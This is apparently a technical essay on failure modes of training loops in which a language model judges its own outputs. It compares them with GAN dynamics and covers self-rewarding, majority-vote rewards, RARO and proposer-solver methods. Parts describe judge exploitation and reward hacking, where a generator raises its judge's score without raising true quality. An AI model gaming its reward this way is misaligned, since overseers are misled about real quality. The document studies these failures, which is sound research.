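# Failure modes when one model both produces and judges its training signal: what GAN training teaches

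## How the two training loops work and where they differ

A self-judging loop trains a language model on rewards that the model gives its own outputs. The model may score its answers, criticise and rewrite them, take a vote among them or use its own confidence as the reward. Developers use these loops mainly to save human labour. Training on human preferences requires many human comparisons, and programs can check answers in mathematics and code but not essays or advice. The reward is therefore a proxy reward, a number that stands in for an answer's true quality or correctness, which nobody measures during training.

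Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, also pair a producer with a learned judge. Researchers have spent more than a decade documenting how this pairing fails and trying to fix it. Some of their findings may apply to language models that judge themselves, but others cannot, because GAN theory depends on features that the two loops don't share.

The same two terms can describe both training loops. The generator (the policy in reinforcement learning) is the model, or the role of a model, that produces the outputs. The judge (the discriminator in a GAN) is the model or role whose verdict becomes the reward.

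### The generative adversarial network

A GAN learns to imitate a collection of data, most often images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the method, compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, who both improve through competition until nobody can tell the forged notes from the real ones.

The generator G is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D is a second network. It receives a sample x, which may come from the real data or from G, and outputs D(x), an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that x is real. The two networks train on one objective from opposite sides:

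$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D assigns real samples a high probability, and the second is high when D assigns generated samples a low probability. Training updates D to increase the sum and G to decrease it. G does not appear in the first term, so it learns about the real data only through D.

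Training alternates between the discriminator, D, and the generator, G. The program draws a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, updates D for k steps, then keeps D fixed and updates G once. Goodfellow and colleagues set k to 1, which requires the least computation, and relied on G changing slowly enough for D to stay near its best response.

For any fixed generator one can work out what that best response is. Write $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for how often x occurs in the data and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ for how often the generator produces it. A single x then contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the objective. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks where a/y = b/(1 − y), which is at y = a/(a + b). So the optimal discriminator is

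$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

If a kind of image is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, D* is 3/4 for that kind. If it is nine times as common in the output as in the data, D* is 1/10. An output's score falls as the generator overproduces it, which corrects the overproduction only if the judge has real data to compare with and keeps up with the generator.

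When D* is substituted into the objective, the result depends only on the generator and equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when it matches the data distribution exactly, at which point D* equals 1/2 everywhere and the judge can do no better than guess at random. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point if both networks have enough capacity and D reaches its optimum at every step.

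Real GANs meet neither condition. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, as a result, training can cycle, the generator can drop whole categories of the data, and the discriminator's loss may poorly reflect how good the images look. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) identify lack of variety and failure to converge as the two common problems.

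"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) warned of two training problems. Early in training, the discriminator D can reject the generator G's poor samples with near certainty, so the term log(1 − D(G(z))) goes flat and G gets almost no gradient. The paper proposed training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point but gives stronger gradients at the start. The second problem can occur when G is trained too long without updating D. G may then map many values of z to the same output, which the paper called "the Helvetica scenario".

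### The KL penalty, DPO and GRPO

Language models that judge themselves mostly borrow their machinery from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to raise the reward model's score. The objective has a second part, the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

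$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward and π the model being trained. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that π and the reference model give to an answer, and β sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, so that the model does not settle on a single high-reward answer. The exact solution to the objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

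Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of that paper, works backwards from this solution and so needs no separate reward model. It takes a prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In plain terms, each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, both measured against the reference model, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. Only the order of the two answers enters the loss. A pair that a judge scored 5 and 1 counts the same as a pair it scored 5 and 4.

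*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses numerical rewards. The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With four answers and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, not to the reward. The original experiments sampled 64 answers per question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that large groups are common in GRPO because the only information the method uses is how each answer's reward compares with the others in its group.

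### One round of self-rewarding

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, describes the best-known self-judging loop. Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, and first trained it with supervised learning on two small sets drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. One set held 3,200 good answers to instructions. The other held 1,630 examples of judging, each with an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote the justifications and scores, and Yuan and colleagues kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as the humans had. The resulting model, M1, is the starting point for the loop.

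1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. M1 writes four responses to each prompt.
3. M1 scores each response out of 5, adding a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does so three times, and the average is the reward.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a DPO pair. If their scores are equal, the pair goes in the bin.
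5. DPO trains M1 on the pairs, which gives M2, and M2 takes over both roles for the next round.

The first round of self-reward used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The paper counts the supervised stage as the first of its three iterations, so M3 results from two rounds of self-reward.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3, a clear gain by the standards of early 2024. In the conference version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues added one more round, which reached 22.97%. The gain per round had shrunk from 5.44 points to 5.06 and then to 2.53, and they expected the improvement to level off. The models also became better judges. M1 agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs and M3 on 81.7%, although no new judging examples had entered the training.

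There are two reasons not to take the win rates at face value. The average answer length more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552, and language-model evaluators tend to rate longer answers higher. Mathematics and logical reasoning also hardly improved, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the method helps a model use what it already knows. They also ran a blind human comparison, and its results pointed in the same direction as GPT-4's, but it covered only 50 instructions and the annotators were the authors.

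### Critiques, votes and confidence

A model can also judge its own output by critiquing and revising it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this. They gave a helpful but unguarded model a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model complied. They then asked the same model to criticise its reply in light of a written principle and to rewrite the reply accordingly. The revised reply advised against the break-in. After several such passes, each with a principle drawn at random, they trained a model on the final revisions. The model gives no score in this stage, but its judgement shapes the text that it later learns to imitate.

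The second stage, unlike the first, uses a reward. The model from the first stage writes two responses to a harmful prompt, a model picks the better one according to a principle, and a separate preference model learns from many such choices. The preference model still learns helpfulness from human labels, but it learns harmlessness only from AI labels. RLHF typically takes at least tens of thousands of human labels, whereas here people wrote only about ten sentences of principles and a few worked examples for harmlessness.

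In the simplest form, a program computes the reward only from the model's own outputs or probabilities, and the model writes no verdict. This is called an intrinsic reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts intrinsic rewards into those based on agreement between samples and those based on the model's certainty.

Majority vote is the standard case of agreement. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers a question many times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Each output that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and GRPO uses these rewards to train the model. If five out of eight samples end in "12", those five get the reward whether or not 12 is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the labels must be reliable for such training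 to succeed. The vote itself provides no evidence that they are.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards certainty, using a measure called self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Self-certainty is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over all tokens and the model's actual distribution, averaged over the steps. The score is low when the probability is spread over many tokens and high when nearly all of it is on one. The hope behind both kinds of reward is that consistent and confident answers are more likely to be right.

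### What self-rewarding leaves out

Before any of these loops existed, *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) compared GANs with a form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic learning, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network learns to predict the reward they will bring. In both designs, only the discriminator or critic has direct access to outside information, and the generator or actor must learn from that network.

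Pfau and Vinyals then described a game in which a GAN is an actor-critic method, with a few adjustments. The actor generates an image. The environment shows the critic either that image or a real one, chosen at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real. The actor cannot affect this reward, so any change it makes that raises the critic's estimate exploits an error in the estimate, and the critic's next updates remove the error. This sets the two networks in a GAN against each other, whereas in ordinary actor-critic learning the actor can increase the actual reward and the networks have complementary objectives.

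By this standard plain self-rewarding is nearer to actor-critic learning than to a GAN, since nothing sets the judge against the generator. But it also lacks what every actor-critic method has, a reward from the environment. Once the seed data are behind it, neither role receives a reward that came from anywhere else. (Outside judgement did enter the 2024 experiments at one point: Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compared checkpoints to decide when to stop training.)

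Self-rewarding training lacks the opposition between generator and discriminator found in a GAN. If a GAN's generator learns a trick that raises its score, the discriminator trains on the resulting samples, labelled "generated", and the trick's score falls. In self-rewarding training, DPO makes the outputs that the judge scored higher more likely, and the judge changes only as a side effect, because it shares weights with the generator. If the judge overrates confident phrasing in one round, nothing in this process specifically corrects that in the next.

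The missing data term is easier to see in a simplified model of the loop. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper that offers guarantees for the method, takes the self-reward of an answer to be the logarithm of its probability under the current model, and takes the current model as the reference. Put that reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, and the model after round t is

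$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 60% and 40%, and β is 1. One round of training raises the probability of the leading answer to 69%, a second to 84% and a third to 96%. The formula doesn't include the correct answer or any data, so training makes the model more likely to give the leading answer whether it is right or wrong.

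Here an output's score rises as the model produces it more often, whereas under D* in a GAN it falls. Majority vote tends the same way as the formula here, since it rewards the most common answer. The formula describes the loop of Yuan and colleagues only loosely, because their model can give a low written score to something it often writes. But nothing in their loop lowers an output's score for being common.

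The KL penalty is at best a partial substitute for the data term. It keeps the generator close to a reference model, which is no more correct than the generator was at the start. If the reference is updated to the latest model after every round, as in the theoretical paper and the iterative version of GRPO, the penalty limits how far the generator moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

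Judges also differ in whether and how their weights change during training. A frozen judge keeps the weights of one snapshot, like the reward model in standard RLHF. A live judge's weights change with the generator's. An opposing judge is trained to detect the generator's outputs, as a discriminator is. Self-rewarding falls between frozen and live, because M1 scores every pair used to train M2 and the judge's weights change only between rounds.

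Researchers disagree about whether a live judge is an improvement. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a frozen judge limits how much a generator can improve, much as Yuan and colleagues had argued earlier. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, argues that judges and generators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Both can be right, because a live judge can adapt to the generator's new outputs but may still share its misconceptions unless something outside the pair corrects it.

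Several methods include what plain self-rewarding leaves out. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) appeared in the same month as the self-rewarding paper and uses real data throughout training. Its model learns to distinguish human answers from those of its own previous version. As in an ideal GAN, training converges only when the distribution of the model's answers matches that of the human answers. The quality of the human answers therefore limits how good the model can become.

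URPO adds outside information to self-judging without setting the generator and judge against each other. A single model, updated throughout training, answers open-ended prompts and ranks its own answers. The same batches also train it to judge, using answers whose correct ranking is already known. The reward for judging is Kendall's τ, which measures how closely the model's ranking matches the known one on a scale from −1 to 1. On RewardBench, a test of judging ability, the model scored 85.15, slightly above a dedicated reward model's 83.55.

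Other recent work restores both parts. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) does so within a single model, which is rewarded in its judging role for telling expert answers from its own. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses a discriminator as the only reward, while *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses one alongside a check for correctness.

| Loop | Does training update the judge? | Does the judge oppose the generator? | Does it see real data? | Does it share the generator's weights? |
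|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN of Goodfellow and colleagues | Yes, in turn with the generator | Yes | Yes, in every batch | No |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | Only beforehand | No | Human comparisons, beforehand | No |
| Self-rewarding of Yuan and colleagues | On seed data, then only as a side effect | No | Seed data only | Yes |
| Second stage of Constitutional AI, by Bai and colleagues | Only beforehand | No | Human labels for helpfulness, none for harmlessness | No |
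| Majority vote or confidence, as classified by He and colleagues | Not directly; the reward shifts as the generator changes | No | No | Yes |
| URPO of Lu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, ranked answers | Yes |
| Shared policy and critic of Cai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, expert answers | Yes |

The guarantee that a GAN's generator ends up matching the data holds only if each of the first three columns is a "yes". Plain self-rewarding has at most a partial "yes" in the first. A failure known from GANs may therefore occur in a self-judging loop for a different reason, or not at all, so the following sections examine each of the five failures separately.

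- In oscillation, the generator returns to old strategies after the judge has lost the ability to catch them.
- In mode collapse, the generator covers only a few of the outputs it should produce.
- In judge exploitation, the generator raises the judge's score without raising true quality.
- In shared error, the model makes the same mistake when it answers and when it judges, so the reward confirms the mistake.
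- In loss of a usable reward signal, the judge's verdicts stop distinguishing better outputs from worse ones, and the generator has nothing left to learn from.

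## Oscillation between generator and judge

GAN training can go on indefinitely without settling. The generator shifts from one kind of output to another, the judge adapts, and the generator eventually returns to the first kind. One explanation is that two networks with opposing objectives tend to circle the solution instead of reaching it. The other is that the judge loses its ability to recognise outputs that the generator has stopped producing. Both explanations assume an opposing judge, which most self-judging loops lack. The clearest case of cycling in a language model comes from a method that adds one.

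### Rotation in a GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built an example small enough to solve by hand, the Dirac-GAN. Every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number, θ. The judge gives a sample x the score ψx, so its only parameter is the slope ψ. The generator trains to raise its own score, ψθ, and the judge trains to lower it. (A high score means "real" here, as in the previous section. The paper uses the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the motion.)

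Training should end at θ = ψ = 0, with the generator on the data and the judge flat. Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data and the judge starts flat. The judge tilts so that scores fall towards the right, which drives the generator left, towards the data. The judge keeps tilting while θ is positive, so its slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data. The generator overshoots, the judge starts to tilt back, and the same thing happens from the other side.

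Near the equilibrium, one training step of size h changes the two parameters as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + h f'(0)\,\psi, \qquad \psi_{\text{new}} = \psi - h f'(0)\,\theta$$

Here f is the function that turns scores into a loss, and f′(0) is its slope at zero, which is 0.5 for the original GAN loss. The matrix of these changes, without the step size, is the Jacobian:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & f'(0) \\ -f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with eigenvalues } \pm i f'(0)$$

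The real part of an eigenvalue determines whether the distance from the equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast the pair rotates. In the Dirac-GAN the real part is zero, so with infinitely small steps the pair would circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance.

Finite steps make matters worse. If one squares both update equations and adds them, the cross terms cancel:

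$$\theta_{\text{new}}^2 + \psi_{\text{new}}^2 = \big(1 + h^2 f'(0)^2\big)\big(\theta^2 + \psi^2\big)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²f′(0)²). With f′(0) = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the factor is about 1.00125. A full turn takes 126 steps, and after 1,000 steps, or about eight turns, the pair is 3.5 times as far away as when it started. A smaller learning rate h slows this outward spiral but cannot reverse it, because the factor is above 1 for every positive h.

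That calculation assumes that both players move at the same time. GANs usually update them in turn, and Mescheder and colleagues found that the Dirac-GAN then circles in stable loops without converging. Training the judge more often doesn't help. In their formula, extra judge steps make the pair rotate faster but, at ordinary step sizes, don't change its distance from equilibrium. Having the judge compare a real sample with a generated one, instead of scoring each separately, doesn't fix this either. Huang and colleagues analyzed this pairwise version in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) and obtained the same two eigenvalues.

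Not every GAN behaves like this. Earlier work proved that training converges when it starts near the equilibrium, provided the data and the generator's outputs are spread smoothly over the whole space. The Dirac-GAN breaks that assumption because its data sit at a single point. Mescheder and colleagues argue that images break it too, since they fill only a thin slice of the space of pixel values. Gradient penalties, which penalize steep slopes in the judge's output, restore convergence in the Dirac-GAN. None of these results covers language models, so the example shows how rotation can arise but isn't enough to predict whether a given language model will rotate.

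### The same game with a judge on the generator's side

If one sign in the Dirac-GAN changes, so that the judge also trains to raise ψθ, the judge's update becomes

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \psi + h f'(0)\,\theta$$

and the eigenvalues become real, ±f′(0). The rotation disappears. Along the line θ = ψ the distance from the equilibrium now grows by a factor of 1 + hf′(0), or 1.05 with the same numbers as before, and 26 steps produce the 3.5-fold growth that took the original game 1,000. The pair runs away to the right if θ + ψ is positive at the start and to the left if it is negative. The position of the data has no influence on where it goes.

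This reversed game is only an illustration, and Mescheder and colleagues did not study it. It resembles the simplified self-rewarding model of the previous section, which makes the leading answer increasingly likely. In both cases, training amplifies whatever direction the starting point sets. Actual rewards usually have a maximum, so in a real run the generator would get stuck near the top score instead of moving toward infinity.

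Most self-judging loops don't exactly match either game. A frozen judge has a constant ψ, so the generator moves in one direction at a steady speed, without rotation or the accelerating growth of the reversed game. In the loop of Yuan and colleagues, the judge changes only as a side effect, so its slope may drift for or against the generator's latest tendencies, and no equation determines which. Comparing the two games shows that rotation depends on the judge's updates working against the generator's. If they don't, there is no reason to expect a cycle, though the generator can still end up far from the desired output.

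### A judge that forgets

The Dirac-GAN's judge has only one parameter, so it cannot give low scores to fakes on both sides of the data at once, even if training required it to. The large networks used as judges in practice could do so, but often don't. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill abruptly while it learns a new one. Each update trains the judge on real data and the generator's current outputs, but not on outputs from a thousand steps earlier, so nothing in the loss keeps the scores of those old outputs low.

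Thanh-Tung and Tran demonstrated the effect on a standard toy problem with eight small clusters of points arranged in a circle. The generator's outputs bunched together in one region. The discriminator at step 3,500 scored fakes from step 3,000 as real, and the bunch travelled around the circle indefinitely. They also kept a set of fake images of handwritten digits and had the discriminator score them repeatedly between steps 10,000 and 200,000. Each image's score fluctuated, seemingly at random. With a gradient penalty, the scores stayed below 0.5, on the "fake" side.

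How badly a discriminator forgets depends on the network and the data. A convolutional network (a type designed for images) forgot less on photographs of faces than the simpler network had on digits, and the generator learned to make recognisable faces. A network of the same design did not converge when trained on CIFAR-10, a more varied collection of small images.

Training the judge on even one old fake may be enough to stop the oscillation in a simple case. Thanh-Tung and Tran gave the Dirac-GAN a judge flexible enough to form a peak at the real data point, 0. When the judge trained only on that point and the current fake, it still produced a slope, and the pair oscillated. After they added one old fake from the other side of the data, the judge formed a peak at 0 and the generator settled close to it. They caution that this doesn't scale easily, because the number of stored samples needed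 to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) argues that a generator can repeat itself because the discriminator forgets. The discriminator learns to recognise a region that the generator overproduces, which pushes the generator elsewhere. Later updates overwrite what the discriminator learned, and with enough further training the generator can return to the old region.

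The generator also contributes to the problem. In *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022) replaced the generator with 2,000 points that moved under the influence of a discriminator, again with eight clusters as the target. When each point moved independently, the cloud split up and soon covered all eight. They then linked the points, so that the discriminator's slope at one point also moved the others, at a fifth of the strength. Such links exist in a real generator because all its outputs depend on the same weights. With the links, the cloud stayed together and moved from cluster to cluster without end. Durr and colleagues call this mode collapse. In GANs, mode collapse and oscillation often occur together, so the generator covers too little of the target at any one time and what it covers keeps changing.

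A language model's outputs also share weights, so one part of this mechanism carries over. But forgetting is less likely to cause a cycle in plain self-rewarding, because the generator would return to an old trick only if the judge had learned to penalise it and then lost that ability. A frozen judge cannot forget, and a judge that changes only as a side effect of the generator's training may well forget but was never trained to penalise the generator's tricks.

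### RARO: a language model with an opposing judge

Cai and colleagues supply the best evidence that language models can cycle as GANs do. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), is for tasks where expert answers exist but no program can check a new answer. One model plays both roles. The generator reasons about a question and writes an answer. The judge, which the paper calls the critic, compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.

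The rewards for the two roles are

$$R_{\text{judge}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{picks the expert}] + \tau_{\text{judge}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

$$R_{\text{generator}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{judge picks the generator}] + \tau_{\text{gen}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

where 𝟙[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the mathematics experiments a tie paid the judge 0.55 and the generator 0.6. A guess between the two answers pays the judge its probability of being right, so it does better to call a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. Ties matter most late in training. If the generator ever matched the experts, a judge without this option could only guess, and the generator's reward would be pure noise.

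The tie rewards also keep the two roles from being completely opposed. Their combined reward is 1 when the judge picks either side and 1.15 when it declares a tie. A judge that can no longer tell the answers apart can therefore safely declare a tie. If it does so every time, each of the generator's answers receives 0.6, and because the rewards are equal, GRPO, which trains both roles, no longer improves the generator.

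Each batch mixes examples of both roles, and one update trains the shared weights on all of them, with a small KL penalty. To prevent forgetting, Cai and colleagues keep a replay buffer of all the answers the generator has produced so far. Half of the judge's training examples come from the buffer and half from the current batch.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models, which are open language models, on two kinds of mathematics problems. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a broad collection of problems. Programs can check the answers in both, so they could compare RARO with ordinary reinforcement learning in which a program supplies the reward. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

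| Task and model size | Before training | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO beat every alternative that had no checker. It came within 3.3 points of training with a checker on Countdown, but fell 7 to 10 points short on DeepMath. Countdown answers are much easier to check than to find, whereas in DeepMath the judge often has to solve the problem itself, which may explain the larger gap. RARO also needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a checker, and each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

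The judge was also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and let the judge choose between them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% for a single answer to 68.4%, so the judge had probably learned more than how to recognise the experts' style.

### What happened without the replay buffer

Cai and colleagues then removed one component at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath.

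| Version of RARO | DeepMath accuracy (%) | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3 | Judge settles at about 70% ties after some 150 steps |
| Separate models for generator and judge | 39.4 | |
| No tie option | 38.6 | |
| Judge sees one answer at a time | 36.9 | Generator's reward varies widely |
| Judge gives its verdict without reasoning first | 35.9 | Judge always says "tie" |
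| No replay buffer | 35.4 | Severe oscillation after about 300 steps, then judge always says "tie" |

The replay buffer made the largest difference. Without it, the judge's reward began to swing sharply after around 300 steps. Cai and colleagues conclude that the generator was rotating through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the judge had forgotten it. Eventually the judge called a tie every time. The tie rewards may explain this, because a judge whose accuracy has fallen below 55% earns more reward by calling ties than by picking a winner.

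Without the buffer, adversarial training reached 35.4% accuracy, no better than the 35.7% from plain supervised training on the expert answers. For each method, Cai and colleagues tested the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, so the 35.4% may come from before the end of the run, and the model may have been worse by then.

The smaller differences in the table are less certain. Each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points because the test set has only 635 problems. The gaps of 1.9 points for separate models and 2.7 points for the missing tie option could be due to chance. The gaps of 5.9 points for the replay buffer and 5.4 points for the judge's reasoning are less likely to be. The exact size of the tie rewards seems to matter little. When Cai and colleagues varied the judge's tie reward between 0.52 and 0.60 and the generator's between 0.2 and 0.6, accuracy on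 the validation problems stayed between 40.2% and 42.0%.

The run without a buffer is limited evidence of cycling, because Cai and colleagues infer that old tricks were coming back from just one reward curve, for one task and one model size. The inference is reasonable, since the remedy that worked is the one the forgetting theory recommends. It also fits experience with games such as StarCraft and Dota, where developers reduce cycling by training their systems against a wide mixture of opponents, according to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026). A replay buffer gives the judge such a mixture.

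The replay buffer did not stop the oscillation when Cai and colleagues trained models to write poems, with about 40,000 published poems as the expert answers and GPT-5 as an outside evaluator. The rewards of both roles oscillated during training, and so did the validation score, although it trended upward. The 7-billion-parameter model's poems still beat the expert poem in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% for the best alternative. Cai and colleagues note that the swings might be harmless, because there are many good ways to write a poem and a model that moves between styles has not necessarily got worse. The rewards were stable on Countdown and DeepMath, where answers are right or wrong.

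### Telling a cycle from noise and drift

In a true cycle, the generator returns to an earlier kind of output because the judge now scores that kind higher than it did in between. A score curve that rises and falls is not enough to establish a cycle, since noise can produce the same curve without such a return. In one-way drift, the outputs keep moving in the same direction or settle in one place. The remedies also differ, since a replay buffer can help against a cycle but won't help if the judge never caught the problem.

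By this definition, nobody seems to have published a measured cycle in a self-judging loop without an opposing judge. This may be partly because many of these loops are short. The original experiment of Yuan and colleagues had only two rounds of self-reward, which is hardly enough to show a cycle. One comparison method in the RARO experiments ran three rounds of DPO that always preferred the expert's answer to the model's own. The smallest model's poetry score went from 48.6 to 10.3 and then to 29.3. With so few rounds, this could be the start of a cycle or just an unstable method with one very bad round.

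Longer records exist for a related kind of training in which a proposer invents tasks and a solver attempts them. These two roles are opposed because the proposer typically gets more reward when the solver struggles. The judge may be a program, a vote or a model. Several of these systems produce curves that look cyclical.

Some of the swings come from the training schedule. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the proposer trains for 5 steps and then the solver for 10. The solver's reward drops sharply at steps 11, 21 and 31, when a batch of new and harder questions arrives, producing a regular sawtooth. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions by searching, also attributes a dip in the solver's reward to harder questions. The reward climbed to about 0.9 and stayed there when the proposer did not learn, but fell after a while when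 it did. The lower reward in these cases does not mean that the solver has lost a skill.

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model that both proposed and solved tasks with separate groups of proposers and solvers. The tasks were small programming puzzles, and running the code determined whether an answer was correct. The single model's success rate rose steadily, without oscillating, and levelled off near 100% within 200 steps, while its puzzles got simpler. By step 100 it was setting programs as trivial as one that multiplies a number by 3. When four proposers faced four solvers, each with its own small set of trained weights on top of a shared model, success rates oscillated throughout training. The oscillation was weaker with one proposer and one solver.

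These swings resemble a GAN's, but the puzzles grew longer and more complex throughout and covered more of the space of possible programs, rather than returning to earlier kinds. The solvers also improved. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, the groups averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for the single model. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe an arms race, in which the lead changes hands while both sides get better. This kind of arms race depends on a check that neither side can influence, which here was running the code. The researchers leave open whether the same would happen with a weaker check.

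RARO's generator and judge shared a single set of weights and still oscillated without the buffer, so sharing weights does not prevent cycling. Opposition within one model can also be stable. In *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes misleading hints for mathematical problems and then tries to solve the problems despite the hints. The hint-writer's reward is the drop in the solver's success rate, measured against known answers. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 7 to 10 points. Zhang and colleagues designed this reward to prevent instability in which one role overwhelms the other, which is a one-way failure rather than oscillation.

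### The closest case to a cycle, and the usual outcome

*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a cycle without an opposing judge. Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, a 2025 method that trains a questioner and a solver in alternation. The questioner learns to write questions that the solver gets right about half the time, and a majority vote among the solver's own answers supplies the labels. Fan and colleagues tested each round's questions on the solvers from the other rounds, using another model, DeepSeek-3.2, to supply the correct answers. The third questioner's questions were harder than before, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again, whereas smooth progress in training should have made the questions steadily harder.

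Here is a small model of how this can happen. Let the solver have ability φ and a question have difficulty τ, so that the chance of a correct answer is σ(φ − τ), where σ is the logistic function, as in DPO. Suppose the ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.5. The solver gets 38% of them right, which is below the target of 50%, so the questioner learns to write easier ones. Meanwhile, training raises the solver's ability to 1. It would now get 62% of the original questions right, so the questioner should have made them harder. Fan and colleagues prove that whenever the solver's ability overtakes the difficulty of the questions in this way, a small step that improves the questioner's current objective makes its next one worse.

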